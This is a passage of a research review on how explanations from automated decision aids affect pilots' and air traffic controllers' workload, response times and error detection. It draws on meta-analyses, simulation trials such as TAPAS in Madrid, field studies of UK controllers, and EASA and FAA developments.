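The fullest review is *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022). They found 17 experiments in safety-critical fields that met their criteria, the oldest from 2014. About half were military, and only two concerned civil aviation.

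In six of the experiments, people responded to recommendations, which is the closest match to a pilot or controller using a decision aid. Three of these found that explanations helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. One experiment found slower responses with explanations, two found faster ones and one found no difference. None of the six found a change in workload. Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that explanations improve performance on this kind of task without adding workload.

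This conclusion is probably too confident. The reviewers counted results instead of combining them statistically, because many papers reported too little data. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, so some experiments that found no significant increase in workload may have been too small to detect one. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people without relevant expertise. Only four used experts, and two of these counted ordinary car drivers as experts.

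The reviewers also write that no experiment found a decline in decision accuracy. But the review cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people given more explanation rejected wrong advice less often and were worse at telling right advice from wrong.

Two meta-analyses from 2023 reach somewhat different conclusions. The first is *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, by Sargent, Walters and Wickens. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites it, along with the narrative reviews, as evidence that explanations can improve the use of advice without taking more time or adding workload. The second, by Rajabiyazdi at the University of Toronto, combined ten studies and found that they did not justify concluding that transparency improves task performance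 on average.

These findings may be compatible, since explanations could help people decide whether to accept a recommendation without improving performance on every kind of task. Individual experiments have also differed on whether explanations increase workload and response time. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016) found that explanations improved performance in managing several vehicles without increasing either, and contrasts this with earlier research that found increases in both.

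#### Where the explanation appears

Two experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, which van de Merwe and colleagues describe, suggest one reason for such disagreements. Licensed nuclear operators received information about what the automation was doing, some of it on their usual displays, beside the equipment the automation controlled. The operators found the task less complex and responded faster to problems.

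In a third experiment, which put the information on separate displays, the operators noticed fewer problems with the plant and made fewer checks. The reviewers suggest that the extra displays drew attention away from the plant, and that operators had too much to monitor. The automation in this experiment also controlled the whole plant, so the location of the information may not be the only cause. But the results suggest that an explanation on a separate screen could be worse for a controller than the same explanation beside the aircraft it concerns.

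The amount of text may also matter. Only two experiments in the review found a higher workload. In one of them, a robot explained its movements in written messages, and the researchers blamed the extra reading for the increase.

#### Differences between people

An average can also hide differences between people. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that explanations helped people who were good at controlling their attention make better use of advice, but did not help those who were worse at it. If this holds in aviation, tiredness or interruptions could remove the benefit even for a well-trained operator. However, the experiment compared different people, not the same people in different states.

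### Signs that people neglected the explanation

Eye tracking provides some evidence about whether people read explanations. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, participants monitored a robotic squad member on a display. Each look at the display lasted longer when it had more symbols for the robot's reasons, predictions and uncertainty. The participants evidently did not ignore the symbols, but the extra looking is itself a drawback. In another experiment, on plans for uncrewed vehicles, eye movements did not differ, which could mean that people took in the explanation easily or that they barely used it.

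A change in behaviour is better evidence that people used the information. The students with confidence information must have read it, because they slowed down and rejected more advice when the aid's confidence was lower. Students seem to have used the charts in the same experiment to confirm correct advice, since they accepted more of it and did so faster. But they did not reject more of the wrong advice, even though the charts showed signs of the error. On those missions they largely neglected the charts, even if they looked at them.

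Telling people to check more carefully may not solve this. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* tested prompts to take time and check the display carefully, shown when a person's trust was inappropriate. The explanations improved accuracy, decision time and workload, but the prompts did not change accuracy.

Users may also neglect explanations more as they gain experience. Zhang and Reicherts found that over-reliance on an aid that only gave recommendations increased with repeated use. It increased even when people used the aid in short sessions spread over a longer period, so fatigue is unlikely to be the whole reason. Most of the experiments on explanations lasted a few hours at most, whereas a pilot or controller would use the same display for years. The experiments may well underestimate how often professionals would stop reading it.

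### How an average can hide late responses

The reviews and most of the experiments compare average response times, which can hide the late responses that matter most near a deadline.

In a made-up example, an operator has 12 seconds to respond. Without an explanation, response times follow a bell curve with an average of 8 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds. The table shows how three possible effects of an explanation would change the results. The last column is the average a researcher would report after leaving out late responses.

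| | True average | Standard deviation | Late responses | Average of responses in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8 s | 2 s | 2% | 7.9 s |
| Every response takes a second longer | 9 s | 2 s | 7% | 8.7 s |
| Longer and more variable | 9 s | 3 s | 16% | 8.1 s |
| Same average but more variable | 8 s | 3 s | 9% | 7.5 s |

In the third row, the explanation adds one second on average but makes late responses about seven times as common. This could happen if people usually glance at the explanation but occasionally stop to work through it. The reported average would rise by only about a quarter of a second because it excludes the slowest responses.

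The reported average is even more misleading in the last row, where the explanation makes some responses faster and others slower, leaving the true average unchanged. Late responses become four times as common, yet the reported average falls, so the researcher would conclude that the explanation had saved time. With a 25-second limit, almost no responses would be late in any of the four rows, so an explanation that looks harmless in an experiment with that limit could still be dangerous with a shorter one.

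This problem could affect the experiment with 131 students. The researchers marked late responses as incorrect and calculated decision times from correct decisions only, so late responses lowered the accuracy scores but did not count towards the decision times. The charts probably didn't cause many late responses, because students had 25 seconds to respond and accepted more of the correct advice when they saw the charts. If Tatasciore and Loft scored late responses the same way, some of the drop in accuracy under the 12-second limit may have come from missed deadlines rather than poor judgement.

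## Explanations before, during and after the decision

Reading an explanation before the advice appears, or after acting on the advice, can't delay the operator's response. But most of the aviation experiments showed the explanation alongside the advice. The evidence on other timings comes mainly from simulations in which operators gave their opinions and from observation of controllers at work.

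### Two prototypes for two time scales

The European project TAPAS built one aid for decisions made a day ahead and another for decisions made within ten minutes. Staff from ENAIRE, Spain's air navigation provider, tried both in simulations of the airspace around Madrid (Valle, Lema and colleagues, *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, 2022). Each trial lasted three days. The researchers watched the participants work, gave them questionnaires and interviewed them afterwards. The paper doesn't give the number of participants.

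#### Planning traffic a day ahead

The first software aid was for flow managers, who try to ensure that no sector receives more traffic than its controllers can handle. It runs through the next day in ten-minute steps. At each step it can hold a flight on the ground for up to ten more minutes, and can also limit a flight's altitude to keep it out of a busy sector. Flow managers normally deal with one overloaded sector at a time, but the aid tries to fix all the overloaded sectors together.

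A neural network makes these decisions. To explain them, the researchers trained a simpler model, a decision tree, to imitate the network. For any flight and any step, the tree shows which factors favoured the decision and which favoured an alternative. Flow managers could see this on a second screen, where they could also compare solutions and replay the whole calculation step by step. The explanation is accurate only if the tree weighs the factors as the network does. Otherwise, the flow manager sees a plausible but incorrect reason for the decision.

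The flow managers found the aid useful and the explanations appropriate, though sometimes hard to access. They said they wouldn't use the step-by-step replay in normal operations, but it would probably help in training and certification. They wanted to see how a solution would affect each sector, along with totals such as the delay saved and the number of flights affected.

These people were planning for the next day, so time pressure is unlikely to be the main reason they had no use for the replay. The replay showed how the algorithm had worked, but their job was to judge the plan. Valle and colleagues also point out that flow managers already trust CASA, a Eurocontrol algorithm that assigns delays, because it solves overloads, even though they can't see how it works.

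#### Resolving conflicts within ten minutes

The second aid, for controllers, projects each aircraft's path ten minutes ahead, recalculates every 30 seconds, and proposes changes of heading, speed or altitude, or a shortcut to a later point on the route. It gives no reasons for its choices. Valle and colleagues expected controllers to have little time to read explanations, so they showed a table of facts about each conflict with a ranked list of solutions.

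Controllers quickly understood the table and said they could do without much of it. They mainly wanted:

- the call signs of the aircraft
- the time left before the conflict
- the predicted separation at the closest point of approach
- the best solution
- when the aircraft should return to its planned route

The controllers preferred to see one solution by default and look up others if they wanted. A drawing of the conflict added no information to what was already on the radar screen. The researchers first put the table on a second screen and later moved it to the radar screen, which pleased the controllers because they no longer had to look away from the traffic.

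Controllers tended to accept solutions they disagreed with if those solutions solved the conflict. Most said that more information wouldn't necessarily have changed their understanding, since time was short and they could rely on their own experience. They may well be right, but they had never seen the fuller explanation they were judging.

In some of the most automated runs, where the aid carried out its own solutions, the researchers also made it malfunction. The controllers noticed every time and took over. This is one of the few studies that tested failures, but it had no comparison with a different display, so the result doesn't show that the table helped. The paper also doesn't describe the malfunctions, which matters because controllers can much more easily catch an aid that stops resolving conflicts than one that recommends a turn five degrees too small.

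#### What the two trials have in common

The trials can't isolate the effect of time pressure, because they differed in the job, the kind of explanation and the people involved, and the researchers applied lessons from the first trial to the second. The similarity between the two groups is more informative, as both cared more about the effect of a solution than about the reasons for it. Chen and colleagues had suggested that the proposed action and the predicted outcome may be enough when time is short, but the flow managers tended to prefer the same information even with a day available.

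Valle and colleagues also report that users appreciated explanations during training but didn't really look into them further once they understood the aid's approach. A designer who sees operators ignore an explanation after six months therefore can't tell from that alone whether the explanation failed or the operators have already learned what they needed from it.

### Four ways to time an explanation

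| When the operator sees the explanation | What it takes from the time budget | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Always | A glance or a full reading with every advisory | Many experiments, with mixed results on time and workload |
| On request | Opening and reading it, in the cases where the operator asks | Records of what pilots opened, and operators' opinions |
| When aid and operator disagree | Reading it in those cases, plus any time spent finding out that they disagree | Designers' recommendations, with no direct test |
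| In training or debriefing | Nothing during the decision, except the effort of remembering | Opinions and field observation, with no test of error detection |

In a hypothetical case, a controller receives 100 advisories, each with an explanation that takes eight seconds to read. Reading all of them takes 800 seconds. If the controller requests only 20 explanations, and each request takes two seconds, the total is 200 seconds. But when the controller does want an explanation, requesting and reading it takes ten seconds instead of eight. If the controller has 15 seconds to respond, that leaves five seconds after reading instead of seven.

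Explaining only the advisories a controller disagrees with would also save reading time, but it requires knowing what the controller would have done. If the controller disagrees with 30 of the 100 advisories, reading those explanations takes 240 seconds. Having the controller enter a solution before seeing each advisory, at five seconds each, would add 500 seconds and remove nearly all the saving. The aid could predict the controller's solution instead, but MAHALO's personal models weren't very reliable at this. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend explaining only disagreements, but MAHALO never tested it. The Spanish controllers give some reason for doubt, since they tended to accept workable solutions they disagreed with and didn't feel they needed to know more.

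The 2016 NASA diversion study has the best records of explanations on request. Pilots in that study opened the source reports and charts less often once they saw a probability of success, so a number that is always visible can reduce how often people ask for supporting information. The other support for providing explanations on request is mostly opinion, such as controllers in the ARTIMATION study saying they wanted on-request tools.

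### The operator who doesn't think to ask

Operators ask for an explanation when something seems wrong, so explanations on request don't help with errors they don't suspect, which are the errors they most need help with. If ten of the 100 advisories are wrong and the controller suspects four of those ten, explanations on request can help with at most those four.

Showing the explanation every time doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because an operator who doesn't suspect an error can still overlook it. The students who chose between uncrewed vehicles caught no more errors when charts revealed them.

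A better reply is that operators can learn which kinds of situation an aid handles badly and check its advice whenever one comes up, even if they have no reason to suspect that particular advice. If three of the six unsuspected errors occur in such situations, the controller would now check seven of the ten errors. The other three, where the aid fails in a way nobody has seen before, would still get through. This reply depends on operators knowing an aid's weaknesses, and two field studies suggest that UK controllers do.

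### How UK controllers work with imperfect tools

Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also held discussions averaging an hour with 12 controllers. Their work is part of Project Bluebird, which is developing AI agents for air traffic control, but they studied the tools controllers already use. Some of these tools warn of conflicts that may occur within a set time.

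One controller said at least half the conflicts a tool showed for a climbing aircraft were never conflicts, and that the skill lay in weeding them out. Another thought a tool was "spot on" 90% of the time, but reported being careful in the remaining cases because "I've been caught out here before". Controllers also share this knowledge with colleagues on the same shift. Procter and Rouncefield call the result "trust contours", a sense of where a tool is more and less reliable. They conclude that an imperfect tool can still be useful, as long as controllers can recognise where it falls short.

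A follow-up, *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), describes how controllers decide what to check. They recognise awkward cases from their own experience or a colleague's, use what they know about how the tool works, and compare it with their other tools when in doubt. They are also trained never to rely on tools alone. Neither study discusses explanations on request, but these habits could lead a controller to open one without suspecting a specific error.

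The studies show that controllers adjust their trust in a tool as they learn its weaknesses. Very little of this adjustment comes from reading explanations in the middle of a decision. The studies don't show how many wrong outputs controllers catch, because they describe how controllers work and don't count their mistakes. Controllers can't report errors they never noticed, and the safety of the whole system isn't a reliable measure of how many they catch because it also depends on colleagues, pilots and TCAS.

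#### Whether this would work for other aids

Controllers can learn well from false conflict alerts because they can look at the two aircraft, see that the aircraft will pass safely, and remember the case next time. This may happen several times in a shift. Controllers get no such feedback when a resolution is slightly less safe than it looks.

Pilots get far less practice with diversions. The Munich group's interviewee had four or five in 12 years. If an aid were wrong in one diversion out of ten, that pilot would get a wrong recommendation about once in 27 years. Pilots who refuse to judge during an emergency how far to trust an aid are being reasonable, since they would have almost no experience to go on. They would have to learn its limits in a simulator or from other crews' reports.

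Telling operators about a limit isn't enough either. The pilots who overlooked the traffic at Hanover knew which factors the aid considered, and the Delft participants who accepted wrong advisories knew that aircraft could broadcast false positions. Operators evidently also need to remember the limit at the right moment, which the UK controllers seem to have learned to do over years of use.

The behaviour of machine-learning aids may also be harder to learn. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warns that this behaviour can be difficult to describe fully, and that changes in operating conditions, data quality or the model itself may affect it. An update could change where an aid fails after a controller has spent two years learning its weaknesses.

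Procter and Rouncefield wrote in 2025 that explanation techniques will be critically important for helping controllers connect an agent's behaviour to the circumstances that produce it. In 2026 they added that interfaces should help controllers calibrate their trust in real time, so that controllers don't have to do all the adapting.

One way to do both would be to teach the limits in training and show a short reminder when one applies. A line such as "traffic not considered" beside the recommendation for Hanover would take a second or two to read. No study has tested this, and operators would probably soon stop noticing a reminder that appeared with every recommendation. Nor has any study compared how operators who studied an aid's failures beforehand and operators who read its reasons live respond to the same wrong advice.

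### What European regulators ask for

EASA's definition of explainability includes an appropriate level of detail and appropriate timing. EASA set out what this means for designers in March 2024, in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper's objectives anticipate future rules, but it isn't definitive guidance. It distinguishes the explanations that engineers and investigators need from "operational explainability", which is for the people using the system.

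How much explanation EASA expects depends on how the aid changes the operator's work. A display that merely improves the detection of nearby traffic needs no special explanations beyond the existing rules for cockpit design. An assistant that proposes a diversion airport does, because the crew has to use its output to make a decision. For such aids, the main objectives ask the designer to:

- decide which outputs need an explanation
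- make the explanation clear, and relevant enough that the operator can use it to judge whether the advice is appropriate
- match the level of detail to the task, the situation and the operator's expertise
- decide when the explanation will be available, given how urgent the situation is
- let the operator ask for an explanation or for more detail
- make sure the explanation is valid

The last of these matters for aids like the Spanish flow tool, whose explanations come from a separate model that approximates the one making the decisions.

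EASA counts knowledge from training as "latent explainability", because operators can use it to work out for themselves why an aid is doing something. It advises that the crew should know beforehand if the aid is about to do something with immediate consequences, such as lowering the landing gear. Information about long-term strategy can come while the aid is acting. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no need for or benefit from a real-time explanation, and suggests giving it afterwards. That fits a pilot responding to a TCAS advisory, but EASA gives no threshold in seconds for what counts as time-critical.

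EASA suggests considering the operator's general trust in the system when deciding how detailed an explanation should be, since operators who trust the system may accept a shorter explanation and those who don't may want a longer one. This is probably right about what operators want, but designing displays this way would give the least information to the operators most at risk of over-reliance.

Two other objectives are more useful for detecting errors. One is to provide procedures and training for when the aid's confidence is low or conditions are outside those it was designed for. The other is to warn the operator in time when conditions make the aid unsafe to use. Such a warning could help an operator who wouldn't have thought to ask, but only when the system can detect the problem.

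The guidance also fills different gaps in the cockpit and the control room. Large aircraft already have to meet a certification standard meant to prevent and manage crew errors, but EASA found no requirement to consider human factors in the design of air traffic management equipment.

#### The state of the rules in late 2026

The detailed rules are still at the proposal stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. EASA's list of recent work for the September 2026 conference doesn't include this second proposal.

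In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal adds further AI techniques and more autonomous systems, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. For an aid that advises a pilot or controller, the conference paper states the general principle that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context", and leaves the designer to show what level that is.

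### The FAA's new traffic planning software

The US FAA launched an AI-supported planning system called SMART in September 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, reports that it combines about 200 streams of data to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and bad weather. According to the FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the system uses a shared picture of airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace conditions to predict traffic flows and recommend routes and departure times that the FAA and the airlines can agree on.

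Most of this happens before departure, with updates through the day. Before the launch, *Flying* reported that officials hoped to predict conditions up to six months ahead and that the first version would cover airspace at 24,000 feet and above. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

SMART's users therefore have hours or more for most decisions, like the Spanish flow managers, and would have time to read an explanation. The fact sheet mentions predictions and recommendations but no explanations of them. If SMART's users are like the flow managers in Madrid, they will mainly want to see how a recommended change affects delays and the load on each sector.
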